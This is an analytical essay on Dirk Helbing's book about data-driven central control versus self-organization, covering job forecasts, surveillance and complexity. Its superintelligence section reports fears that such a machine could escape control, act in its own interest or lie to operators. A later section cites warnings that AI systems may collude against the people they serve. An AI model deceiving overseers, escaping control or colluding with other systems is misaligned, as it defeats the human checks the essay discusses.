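# Dirk Helbing's "The Automation of Society Is Next: How to Survive the Digital Revolution"

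## What is the book, and who read it?

*The Automation of Society Is Next: How to Survive the Digital Revolution* is a 2015 book that Dirk Helbing wrote for general readers and published himself. Helbing, who is German, trained as a physicist and became professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich.

Helbing argues that automation will spread beyond factories and cars to society, by which he means that data-driven systems will come to guide or make the decisions through which people and institutions coordinate. He sees two ways to build such systems. Under top-down control, one centre (a government, a company, perhaps an AI) collects the information and issues the decisions. Under self-organization, order arises from local interactions among a system's parts, without a central controller. *The Digital Society*, a draft of the book's introduction (Helbing, 2015), describes the choice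 as between a future in which powerful information systems control everyone's decisions from above and one of "bottom-up participation, creativity, and diversity". Helbing thinks top-down control is both dangerous and unworkable.

Both futures depend on Big Data, meaning data sets too large for standard methods. In this book, it mostly means the traces people leave when they use digital devices. According to the draft introduction, people were making 700,000 Google queries and 500,000 Facebook posts a minute at the time, and phone locations and shopping records added to the data. Helbing (2015), in *The Automation of Society Is Next*, asks whether such data about everyone could feed a "crystal ball" that predicts society's future and a "magic wand" for ruling the world by steering people through the information it shows them. He also asks whether a "wise king" or "benevolent dictator", someone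 well-meaning who controls both, might then take charge. These images recur throughout the book.

Helbing's career explains much of his preference for order from below. He was born in Aalen in 1965 and studied physics in Göttingen and Stuttgart, according to *Dirk Helbing*, a profile on the website of the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, an institute for advanced study where he was a fellow. Physicists often explain large patterns by the interactions of small particles, and Helbing did the same with people. His best-known work, the social force model, treats each pedestrian as a particle drawn toward a destination and pushed away from walls and other pedestrians. If enough simulated pedestrians walk in both directions along a corridor, they form lanes, although the model has no rule about lanes. He later worked on motorway jams, crowd disasters and traffic lights that respond to local traffic.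 It is less clear whether any of this applies to economies and parliaments. Helbing raises this doubt himself in the draft, noting that people, unlike machine parts, won't necessarily follow the rules that produce the desired result.

### FuturICT, the project before the book

The draft introduction traces the research behind the book to Helbing's experiences of clashes between neo-Nazis and left-wing students in Göttingen, the flood that hit Dresden in 2002 while he worked there, and the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis convinced him that societies needed new ways of thinking about social and economic systems. In 2010 he launched FuturICT, a bid for one of two research "flagships" that the European Union planned to support with 1 billion euros each.

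In *New Ways to Promote Sustainability and Social Well-Being*, Helbing (2013) described the plan while the bid was still one of six candidates. It had three main parts. A "Planetary Nervous System" would measure the state of the world in real time through a global network of sensors, including the internet. A "Living Earth Simulator" would use those data to answer "what if" questions, so that a government could simulate a policy before adopting it. A "Global Participatory Platform" would open these tools to the public. Observatories would also watch the financial system and conflict-prone regions for early signs of trouble.

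Scientists would upload modelling components for the simulator to an open store, similar to an app store, and users would study a problem with several models at once instead of getting a single official answer. Despite its name, the simulator was not meant to be one giant model of the Earth.

Helbing argued that the project would repay the investment many times over if it cut losses from problems such as financial crises, crime and corruption by just 1%. He put the losses from the financial crisis at 20 trillion dollars and the cost of crime and corruption at about 2 trillion a year. The arithmetic holds, since 1% of the crisis losses alone is 200 billion dollars, but the 1% reduction is an assumption. The 10 to 30% improvement he thought one could actually expect is also an assumption, based on earlier successes in managing complex systems. His main example of those successes was urban traffic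 lights, which are very different from a banking crisis.

The bid attracted a large following. By Helbing's account, research communities formed in more than 25 European countries, well over 100 academic institutions and about as many companies wanted to join, and partners promised around 90 million euros of co-funding for the first two and a half years. Scientific American featured it in its Christmas 2011 issue as the top world-changing idea. FuturICT reached the final round but lost, "contrary to everyone's expectations".

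Helbing reports, without naming the critics, that some people objected that FuturICT was itself a closed machine for predicting everyone's future. He rejects this, saying the simulator was to be an open, participatory platform committed to protecting people's privacy. But the worry was reasonable. People have also called FuturICT a crystal ball, and a worldwide system that mines tweets, blogs, search trends and sensor data in real time for signs of coming conflict is uncomfortably close to what the book warns against.

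Helbing also gave a more technical answer, writing that FuturICT would not need or want "all the data in the world" and did not aim to model each individual in detail. Trends, norms and cultural shifts are collective, so researchers can study them without knowing everything about the people involved. He added that most complex systems behave probabilistically, so nobody could predict them exactly anyway.

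This answer is fairly good about the models but weaker about the data. Someone usually has to collect individual traces before anyone can aggregate them, and whoever controls the system later may prefer them unaggregated. Openness, decentralization and democratic control were meant to prevent that, but the flagship money went elsewhere, so nobody found out whether these promises about the design would have held at that scale. A much smaller successor, FuturICT 2.0, received European funding from 2017.

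### "Google as God?"

After his bid failed, Helbing began to fear a digital arms race in which governments would each build their own systems and the shared, open one would never exist. He had noticed that the United States launched Big Data programmes worth 150 million dollars or more during the bid. He wrote a short essay to warn the public.

*Google as God?* (Helbing, 2013) begins with a quotation from Ira Hunt, then chief technology officer of the CIA, who said that the agency tries to collect everything and keep it forever, and that it was nearly able to "compute on all human generated information". The essay dates from April 2013, about two months before Edward Snowden's disclosures. Its remark that the National Security Agency might hope to become almighty by collecting all the world's data must have sounded more speculative then than it did by that summer.

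A few pages already contain much of the book. Helbing describes how companies and secret services profile people and influence them. He then argues that a benevolent dictator with supercomputers could not make the best decisions for everyone, because the computation required grows explosively with the size and complexity of the system. Even optimizing a big city's traffic lights in real time takes too much computation. He also argues that a society needs privacy to produce new ideas, and ends with a sketch of a "democratic, participatory market society", in which people join projects on open platforms and data are available to all.

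Helbing had already made the point about computing in the case for FuturICT, where he gave the impossibility of optimizing complex systems from outside as a reason to fund a new science of them. In the essay, he uses the same premise to warn anyone who hopes to run a society from a data centre. By the time he wrote the book, he had changed his mind about who was likely to build the big information systems, and for what purpose, but not about complexity.

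After writing the essay, Helbing typed its title into a search engine and found the "Church of Google", a website with nine proofs that Google is God, including that it is everywhere at once and is the nearest thing to an all-knowing being. He suspected that the site was a joke, but he raised the question of whether Google is God in the book, where it later supplied a chapter title. He also insisted that his target was not Google, the NSA or any particular AI, and that the danger would exist even if every institution holding the data had the best intentions.

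### Drafts and editions

Helbing posted excerpts from the book's chapters on the FuturICT blog in the weeks before January 2015, then posted the introduction on 19 January. In a footnote, he apologized that the text was not quite ready, asked for criticism, and explained that he often felt it was more important to share his thoughts right away than to perfect the book. The science writer Philip Ball was among those he thanked for comments on the manuscript.

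The finished book came out later that year through CreateSpace, Amazon's self-publishing service. This was quick, but it meant Helbing didn't have to satisfy an outside publisher that his evidence was sound. An editor might have queried some claims in the draft introduction, such as a forecast about machine abilities credited only to "experts".

Springer, a large academic publisher, released a much expanded second edition under a new title, *Next Civilization* (Helbing, 2021). Its fourteen chapters keep most of the original plan. The first chapter's summary begins with almost the same sentence about smartphones, tablets and app stores as the January 2015 draft. "Complexity Time Bomb", which the draft announced as a chapter, is now the second, and "Google as God?" is the fourth. The other subjects on the draft's list, including self-organization, real-time feedback, reward systems, co-creation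 and collective intelligence, fit into the chapters on how society works and on the economy.

Judging by their subjects, four chapters are additions:

- "A Planetary-Scale Threat" takes stock of what went wrong in the meantime, with social media spreading fake news and hate speech, and Big Data strengthening businesses and secret services more than citizens.
- "Digital Democracy" proposes online platforms for participation and "City Olympics", in which cities would both compete and cooperate. It refers to the coronavirus emergency, so at least part of it must be late.
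- "Democratic Capitalism" deals with money, taxes and a "socio-ecological finance system" that would tie incentives to measurements of environmental impact.
- "Summary: What's Wrong with AI?" closes the book with a plea for technology that empowers people.

Helbing's tone had also darkened. In the 2015 draft he called the digital revolution the biggest opportunity in a hundred years and told readers not to be pessimistic. In May 2020, in the abstract of a talk at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, he wrote that the options then available ranged from "surveillance capitalism to technological totalitarianism". The new sixth chapter is subtitled "How Much Worse Can it Get?"

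### Few reviews, and a manifesto that travelled further

Signed reviews of the book are hard to find, and the online bookseller Bookbot lists it with no reader ratings. Mentions of the book are usually connected to Helbing himself, such as the recommended reading on his profile in Berlin and the further reading under an article on which he was lead author.

That article reached many people the book did not. In 2015 the German popular science magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft published "Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur" (digital democracy instead of data dictatorship), which became known as the Digital Manifesto. Helbing's eight co-authors included the economist Bruno Frey, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the biologist and former ETH president Ernst Hafen, and Yvonne Hofstetter, a lawyer who ran an AI company. Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) published the English version in Scientific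 American, the German magazine's sister publication, on 25 February 2017.

Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* includes the book's title in its text, saying that after automated production and self-driving cars, "the automation of society is next". The book's crossroads, wise king and magic wand also appear in the article. Its nine authors added examples from current politics, including Singapore's use of data in government, reports of a Chinese "Citizen Score" and a British surveillance programme called Karma Police. Their main target was "big nudging", the use of Big Data to tailor small pushes to each person, and they ended with ten principles for a decentralized digital society.

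The German and English versions differ slightly. In *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, a reprint of the German text, Helbing, Frey and colleagues (2017) worry that one search engine with about 90% of the European market could let Silicon Valley steer Europe by remote control. The English version makes this a general remark about "many countries". The German text also says algorithms will probably displace half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years, while the English says they threaten about half.

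Two named critics objected to the manifesto, but they disagreed about its tone. Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht, writing in FIfF-Kommunikation (2015), the journal of a German association of computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility, called it valuable and important. But on a first reading he found it not biting enough, and too mixed and too loosely argued to reach people who were not already worried. The AI researcher Tarek Besold (2017) called it alarmist where it should have been alarming, and argued that it damaged its own cause. His critique, *Wider Vernunft und besseres Wissen?* (roughly, "against reason and better knowledge?"), appeared in the same Springer volume as the German reprint. The nine authors do not seem to have answered him in print.

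Both complaints have some merit. The manifesto repeats warnings that superintelligence may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and asks whether this is alarmism without really answering. It suggests, without evidence, that fitness bracelets from health insurers might lead to more hip operations. It calls state paternalism through nudging "a totalitarian regime with a rosy cover". Such passages will probably put off sceptics, whom the manifesto needed to persuade, though readers who already share the fear can overlook them.

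The Digital Manifesto, which Spektrum printed in its January 2016 issue, is still remembered, at least in Germany. In a paper on Europe's digital sovereignty, acatech (2026), the German national academy of science and engineering, cites "Helbing et al. 2016", almost certainly the manifesto, first in a list of declarations that also includes the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism and the Contract for the Web, both from 2019. The citation is one entry in a footnote, so it is evidence that people remember the text as an early example of its kind, but not much evidence that they still argue with it.

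## How far did Helbing expect machines to replace people?

Helbing's forecast about work starts from the history of economic sectors. In the draft chapter *Genie Out of the Bottle* (Helbing, 2014), he notes that farming provided 80% or more of jobs 300 years ago and now provides about 3% in some industrialized countries. Industry grew in its place, providing more than 30% of jobs in developed countries at its peak. Factories then became so efficient that half of those jobs disappeared, and Helbing expected industry's share to fall below 10%. Services then grew to as much as 70% of jobs, helped by the spread of schooling from the 1870s. Helbing argued that robots, algorithms and computers would now replace more than half of service jobs too.

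Farming and industry together would soon provide 10 to 15% of jobs. If services lost more than half of their 70%, they would provide less than 35%. Helbing doesn't add these figures up, but the three sectors together would provide less than 45 to 50% of jobs. This fits the draft introduction, where Helbing says that in two decades or so, under half of people will have jobs in agriculture, industry and services. He must mean under half of workers, since many people don't have jobs anyway. In Canada, for example, about 21 million people have jobs, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026), which is only around half the population, including children and pensioners.

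The history gives more support to Helbing's prediction that service jobs would shrink than to his timeline. Farming took three centuries to shrink, while he expected services to do so in about two decades. His timeline was so short because he also expected computers to match human brainpower in 10 to 15 years. He therefore thought machines might take over the work of doctors, care workers, scientists, lawyers, managers and politicians, and to some degree that of teachers and even parents, since Korea was testing robots for child care.

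### Why he expected unrest

Helbing expected a fourth, "digital" sector, which produces information and knowledge, to create new work for at least some of these people, as industry had once done by making goods for mass consumption. But old jobs could vanish before societies had built the institutions to provide new ones, and delayed adaptation makes systems unstable.

Motorway traffic, one of Helbing's research subjects, shows how reacting late can make a change more abrupt. A driver who reacts late to a slowing car has to brake harder than that car did, the next driver brakes harder still, and eventually someone stops. Helbing feared that societies that adapted too late would face a "sudden, harsh, and discontinuous" change, which could lead to financial crises, conflicts or wars. He thought they had about 20 years to prepare, and pointed out that planning and building a road often takes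 30 years.

Helbing listed 30 countries with recent unrest, including Syria, Ukraine, Brazil, Sweden and Switzerland, as possible early warnings. This is weak evidence, because civil wars and riots have many causes and a list this broad would fit almost any theory of why societies become unstable. He suggested that African countries were moving from farming to industry, some Asian countries from industry to services, and rich countries from services to the digital economy. But he didn't check whether unrest was more common where jobs were changing fastest.

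The economist Carl Benedikt Frey's 2019 book *The Technology Trap* provides better evidence. In a review on an LSE blog, Liam Kennedy reports Frey's finding that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real weekly wages rose by only 12%. Workers saw little improvement for decades, and some smashed machines in the Luddite uprisings. Helbing was right that a transition can be good for a country in the long run and still miserable for a generation. But he also claimed that mass unemployment accompanied every earlier transition, and Frey describes a more varied history. When factories adopted electricity, workers could produce more and earn more, and unions fought for a share of the gains rather than opposing the machines.

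The forecast is vaguest about the digital sector. Helbing didn't estimate how many people it would employ, though he hoped that many would create their own work in a participatory market society. Official statistics count most programmers and data analysts as service workers, so a country could move a long way toward the economy he described without its service sector appearing to shrink.

### Half of all jobs?

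Helbing gave a blunter forecast in April 2015 in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (Helbing, 2015), a paper that shares the book's thesis. He wrote that experts believed about 50% of current jobs in industry and services would be lost in the next 10 to 20 years, but he didn't name the experts. A nearby footnote cites a TEDx talk by the data scientist Jeremy Howard about computers that can learn, which is weak support for a forecast about half the workforce.

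The number and the period closely resemble, and may come from, a more famous estimate by Frey and Osborne (2013). In *The Future of Employment*, they put 47% of US employment in occupations at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They began with 70 occupations that they and a group of machine learning researchers felt confident about, labelling each one 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then described every occupation by nine variables for things machines found hard, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion.

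From the 70 labels, an algorithm learned how the nine variables related to automation. It gave each of 702 occupations a score, f, and converted it to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of zero means 50%. Frey and Osborne called a probability above 70% high risk. When they hid half of the labels in tests, the algorithm predicted them fairly accurately, which shows that their judgements were consistent but not that they were correct.

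The 47% is Frey and Osborne's estimate of the share of jobs existing in 2010 that machines could potentially take over, not a forecast of how many will disappear. They said they were not trying to predict the future mix of occupations, and they left out any new work that automation might create. An employer may also keep people in a job that a machine could do, because of cost, law, habit or customers' wishes. In his sentence, Helbing treats jobs that could be automated as jobs that will be lost, and he leaves out most of the uncertainty.

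### The labour market in 2026

Mass unemployment has not arrived so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the labour market, since employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and the rate fell only because people stopped looking for work. The labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. Still, 4.0% is far below the unemployment "much beyond the levels that our current socio-economic system can handle" that Helbing feared if new jobs came too slowly.

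The main reason to take the forecast seriously is the fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the payroll records of several million US workers. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

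This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because they dismissed them. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, and is flat or rising where they use it to assist workers. This looks like an effect of AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

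Researchers elsewhere have found mixed results. In a Banque de France post, *Generative AI* (2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. But employment at firms that used AI intensively was about what one would expect from other firms. A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The French Treasury concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that it was too early to determine AI's total effect.

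Helbing's two decades run to about 2035, so his forecast could still prove right. He also expected a sudden change if societies adapted late, so a first decade with little change is only weak evidence against him. But more than half of service jobs would now have to disappear in about nine years, and employers don't seem to be planning for anything like that. Genre and Parpais report that in a 2026 Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms, two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were already using generative AI. On the whole, the firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

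### As clever as a brain

Helbing's forecasts about machines have held up better than his forecast about jobs. In January 2015 he reported that experts expected computers to beat people at every individual task in 5 to 10 years and to reach "brain-like functionality" in 10 to 25. By April the second range had widened to 5 to 25 years. Again he didn't name the experts, and a forecast with such a wide range is hard to get wrong.

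His own reasoning was mostly about hardware. Processing power had been doubling about every 18 months, and at that rate it would grow roughly a hundredfold in ten years and a thousandfold in fifteen. He also compared the brain's 100 billion neurons with supercomputers that had a hundredth as many transistors but ran 20 million times faster. By simple multiplication, the supercomputers of 2015 were already 200,000 times ahead of the brain. They couldn't do what a brain does, so the comparison is little help in predicting when machines would become intelligent.

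The forecast about single tasks came due in 2025 and failed, though it was not wildly wrong. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 test on economically valuable tasks in which AI systems matched or outperformed professionals nearly half the time. Progress since then has been very fast. By late 2026 the best systems have proved mathematical results that people had tried to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes about images that most people would find easy, and robots are well behind software. Whether this counts as brain-like depends on what Helbing meant by the term, and the range he gave for it runs to 2040.

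Helbing assumed that job losses would quickly follow once machines could do people's work. By 2026, much of that ability had arrived without the job losses, which suggests that the delay can be longer than he expected.

Helbing was more cautious about what learning from data could achieve. Some enthusiasts claimed that enough data would make scientific theory unnecessary. In the April paper, he proposed testing this claim by seeing whether a learning algorithm could discover the laws of nature from experimental data, without human knowledge. Today's leading models don't settle the question, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including physics textbooks.

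### Superintelligence

The same paper discusses superintelligence, meaning machines more intelligent than people. Helbing thought such machines were only a matter of time and suggested, without giving evidence, that they might already exist. He quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak, then said that he thought "more positively" about AI.

Helbing worried first about error. A machine that learns from data will find some meaningless patterns, and it may be prejudiced, as people are. He imagines two identical superintelligent machines in different places. They would learn different things from different information and sometimes reach conflicting conclusions, so at least one of them would be wrong. Their answers, however clever, would be opinions, and someone who used them to reshape a whole society could do enormous damage.

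He also thought a superintelligence might escape control, act in its own interest or lie. Even an obedient one would attract criminals, extremists and anyone else who wanted power. Hackers had already broken into systems at the Pentagon and the White House, so he saw no reason to think its owners could keep it secure.

Helbing wanted governments to regulate superintelligences with help from independent scientists. He thought operators should monitor the machines closely and build in a means of destroying them. He also wanted other people to check the machines' important conclusions independently, and humans to remain able to judge their recommendations. More unusually, he wanted opposition parties and their experts to have access to the machines too, because choosing a machine's goal is a political decision.

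This last proposal is the most interesting, since a government with sole access to such a machine would have a huge advantage over its critics. But every additional user might misuse it or let it be stolen, which was one of Helbing's own fears. Operators have to realize that something is wrong before they use the means of destruction, and a machine that lies could keep them from noticing. Helbing offers no method for giving a machine good goals to begin with, so his safeguards mostly take effect after something has gone wrong.

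### Would many systems be safer than one?

Helbing favored investing in distributed collective intelligence, in which many people and systems with different knowledge solve problems together, rather than building "a few extremely powerful super-intelligences." No single failure would then bring down everything, and a badly chosen goal would not apply to everyone at once.

The argument depends on the systems failing in different ways. Helbing says human crowds are wise only if people judge information separately and decide independently, and the same should hold for machines. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that they often make the same mistakes. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended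 to share errors even when different companies had built them. A hundred AI advisers might therefore provide only about as many independent judgments as a handful of people deciding separately.

Coordination from below isn't always better, either. Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which agents could split up, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. Teams of equals had a modest advantage at searching the web. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Agents that worked in parallel without checking one another also multiplied errors far more than a coordinated team did. These were small teams doing office-like tasks, so the results don't show how to run a society, but they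 suggest the best arrangement depends on the problem.

Different systems can also fail together. Helbing mentions the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when financial markets temporarily lost almost $1 trillion. Many firms' trading programs were reacting to one another faster than people could follow, with no central machine running the market.

Competition is a further danger. Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that groups of advanced systems may fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude against the people they are supposed to serve. Collusion would be a particular problem for Helbing, because having AI systems check one another is useful only if they don't collude. Rival owners may also drop safeguards to keep up, which would be a version of the digital arms race he began to fear when FuturICT failed to win flagship funding.

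Helbing's partial answer to this was to have automation affect only small parts of a larger system, with engineered breaking points between them to stop failures from spreading, as fuses do in a house. That could contain something like the flash crash. It would do less about an arms race, because a company or government that thinks it is falling behind has little reason to add breaking points that its rivals go without.

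## Why did Helbing think surveillance and central control would fail?

In *Crystal Ball and Magic Wand*, a draft chapter from October 2014, Helbing asks the reader to imagine being president of a country and wanting its people to be safe, healthy and rich. Such a president would want evidence for every decision, and might collect all the data available in case some proved useful later. Earlier rulers couldn't do this, but by 2014 companies had gathered up to 3,000 pieces of personal information on each of almost a billion people. Studies of phone and GPS records suggested that more than 90% of people's movements were predictable, because people mostly follow routines.

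The Crystal Ball would extend such predictions to the rest of society, perhaps by simulating everyone in the world. The Magic Wand would steer people by selecting the information they see, as personalized search results and advertisements already did to some extent. Helbing assumes that the wise king who holds both tools means well, that his subjects obey, and that he only has to do better than existing governments, not be perfect. Computers already helped to fly large aircraft and made about 70% of financial transactions, so it seemed plausible that they would eventually make better administrators and politicians too.

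Helbing estimated that such a system could save more than 1 trillion dollars a year, assuming the same 10 to 30% improvement as he had for FuturICT. His figures roughly support this if one accepts that assumption. His case for FuturICT had put losses from crime and corruption at 2 trillion dollars a year, and he added 750 billion euros (then about 1 trillion dollars) for cybercrime in Europe. A financial crisis as costly as the one in 2008, occurring once a decade, would add another 2 trillion a year. Cutting these losses by 20% would save 1 trillion. Although Helbing wrote that a responsible politician could hardly refuse such an investment, he went on to say that the system "would not work".

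### The complexity time bomb

A driver can control a car with thousands of parts, but nobody controls traffic in the same way. Helbing's draft chapter *Complexity Time Bomb* (2014) describes an experiment in which Yuki Sugiyama of Nagoya University and colleagues asked people to drive around a circular track. The cars moved smoothly until one happened to slow down, which set off a jam that travelled backwards around the track. Above a critical density of cars, even the smallest disturbance grows as it passes from driver to driver, however skilled and well-intentioned the drivers are.

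Failures can also spread through networks. On 4 November 2006, operators switched off a power line in Ems, Germany, to let a ship pass. They had run a computer simulation first, but hadn't checked what would happen if another line failed at the same time. Within minutes there were blackouts from Germany to Portugal. In a later simulation of the European grid, researchers found that adding capacity in some places would have made such a cascade bigger, because weak links act as circuit breakers.

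The "complexity time bomb" is Helbing's claim that people have connected the world's systems so tightly that they will sooner or later run out of control, even with good data, technology and intentions. The danger comes when damage spreads from one part to the next faster than the parts recover. Ordinary risk planning, in which planners multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results, may then fail too. If each further step of a cascade is half as likely as the last but does three times the damage, it adds 1.5 times as much to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. Real losses are finite, so this calculation doesn't give planners a useful estimate.

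The mechanism is real, but it is an odd argument against central control in particular. No central controller ran the traffic on Sugiyama's track or the American banks that failed one after another in 2008. These were failures of local interaction, which is what Helbing wants to rely on instead. Governments and central banks helped contain the banking crisis, and after the 2006 blackout, European grid operators set up shared centres to coordinate across borders. The argument better supports circuit breakers and spare capacity, which centralized and decentralized systems can both use. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, automatic systems cut the link to France, and most of Europe kept its electricity.

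"Sooner or later" also makes the claim hard to test. Helbing reports that he noticed unusual fluctuations in share prices and sold his stocks in 2007 while waiting for a plane. In spring 2008 he and two co-authors wrote an essay warning that the financial system was becoming unstable, which newspapers rejected as too complicated. He was right, but this is only one case. It also suggests that a Crystal Ball could sometimes warn of instability even if it couldn't predict the timing or trigger of a crash, and such warnings would be very useful to a wise king.

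Helbing doubts that a "Crystal Ball" could predict society accurately. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions eventually produce completely different outcomes. A model with many parameters may fit random details of past data and then predict badly. People also react to forecasts, so a ruler might have to keep his predictions secret for them to come true. Helbing concludes that forecasts of society will be probabilistic and mostly short-term.

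Weather forecasts have the same limits, and people still use them. A king who measures the results of his decisions and adjusts them every week doesn't need to see ten years ahead. Helbing's point matters more for decisions whose effects take years to appear, such as those on schools or pensions, because the king would learn of his mistakes too late to correct them easily.

### Five million suspects

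Helbing argued that mass surveillance would produce too many false alarms. Suppose that 500 terrorists live among 500 million people, and a surveillance system recognizes 99% of them. It finds 495 and misses 5. If it also wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, it produces about 5 million false suspects. The chance that a flagged person is a terrorist is therefore 495 / (495 + 5,000,000), or about 1 in 10,000.

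Although the surveillance system classifies 99% of people correctly, almost everyone it flags is innocent, because innocent people outnumber terrorists by a million to one. Even if it wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 innocent people, it would produce 50,000 false suspects, or about 100 for every terrorist it found.

Helbing concludes from this that large-scale surveillance is not an effective way to fight terrorism, but that doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone. A flag raises the probability that someone is a terrorist from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and investigators can then look more closely. A second test with the same error rates would leave about 490 terrorists and 50,000 innocent people. A third would leave about 485 terrorists and 500 innocent people, so roughly half the remaining suspects would be guilty. Doctors do something similar when they follow a cheap screening test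 with a more accurate one.

But a second test works only if its errors are independent of the first test's. A second algorithm that uses the same phone records will probably flag many of the same innocent people. There are also too few terrorists for anyone to measure the error rates well, and the second test means prying further into the lives of 5 million people.

Helbing also reports that about 40,000 suspects had undergone special screening at airports since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that 99% turned out to be innocent. He presents this as a failure, but if the other 1% were guilty, the screening did about a hundred times better than the system in his example. This suggests that it is better to investigate people when there is a particular reason to suspect them. Helbing makes a similar point in his comparison with medicine, where he thinks doctors should usually test only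 patients with worrying symptoms.

More data may not help if the system looks for the wrong thing. Helbing calls this an error of the third kind and gives the example of risk models that made many financial products look safe before 2008.

### Can computers keep up?

Helbing didn't think faster computers would make central control work. By his figures, the amount of data doubled every 12 months and processing power every 18. In three years, data would grow eightfold and processing power only fourfold, so the share of data that computers could process would halve.

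Controlling something doesn't require all the data, though, and much of the data is duplicates, holiday videos and machine logs. Helbing himself had said that FuturICT would not need all the world's data, and he wrote in his April 2015 paper that an explanatory model with a little data of the right kind is often superior. The king could use such models too. Helbing argues more convincingly that the king may not know which data matter. He compares this to a spotlight that can illuminate anything but leaves everything else dark, and notes that governments failed to foresee the financial crisis and the Arab Spring.

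The growth rates haven't held either. The market research company IDC estimated in 2021 that the world had created or copied 64.2 zettabytes of data in 2020, and expected the amount to grow by about 23% a year until 2025. At that rate, it would double in a little over three years. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading AI models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, mainly because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer. These numbers don't measure quite the same things as Helbing's, but nothing in them suggests that processing is falling behind.

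The manifesto contains a much wilder forecast. According to the Scientific American version, 150 billion sensors would be online in about ten years, and the amount of data would then double every 12 hours. At that rate, in under four months the world would have more bytes of data than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Helbing thought that complexity would grow faster still. He writes that two kinds of object can combine to make a third, three kinds allow six, and six allow 720 (6 factorial, or 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). But these are counts of what could exist, and a government only has to deal with what does exist. Chess has far more possible games than any computer could examine, and computers still play it better than people.

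He also argues that many optimization problems are "NP-hard", which he explains as too demanding even for supercomputers to handle in real time. In the term's narrower technical sense, a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether such methods exist is the P versus NP question, which is still open, although OpenAI's AI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

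NP-hardness concerns the difficulty of solving every case of a problem exactly, which a government rarely needs to do. Finding the shortest route through many stops is NP-hard, but delivery companies plan routes every day by accepting ones that are close to the shortest. Dividing an NP-hard problem among many people does not make it easy either. If a thousand local controllers can find a good solution by reacting to their neighbours, a central computer could follow the same rules, provided it received the same information in time.

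The nine-author manifesto mentions that limits on data transfer lead central systems to disregard local knowledge. This point doesn't depend on any theorem about computing, because a shopkeeper knows things that no database contains, and conditions may change before a report reaches the capital. That is a good reason to leave many decisions to people on the spot, but a truly wise king would know this and delegate them.

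### Would the Magic Wand work?

Even if the king could calculate what people should do, he would still have to get them to do it, through open commands or big nudging. Helbing feared big nudging more because people might not notice it. In the April paper, he argues that nudging would damage the independent judgement that makes crowds wise. People who are constantly steered get less practice at solving problems, and it becomes unclear whether they or those steering them are responsible for a bad choice. He also expected pressure on minorities and a "diversity collapse", in which many people behave alike and society loses its source of new ideas.

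Helbing cites an experiment he had worked on. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate the answers to six factual questions, on subjects such as geography and crime, five times each. Between rounds, some students saw their group's average estimate, some saw everyone's estimates, and some saw neither. Those who saw other people's estimates gave more similar answers and became more confident, but their groups did not become more accurate.

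Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), however, found in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* that when everyone in a network had equal influence, exchanging estimates made the group's average more accurate, partly because people with worse estimates revised them more. When one person was at the centre, the group drifted towards that person's view, which could make the average more or less accurate. So influence doesn't always spoil collective judgement, but influence from a single centre is risky, which fits Helbing's case against the king.

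His account of diversity is less consistent. He warns that manipulation will make everyone alike, and also that personalized information will split society into groups that no longer understand each other. Both could happen at once if people became more alike within each group, but then almost any change in public opinion would seem to confirm the theory.

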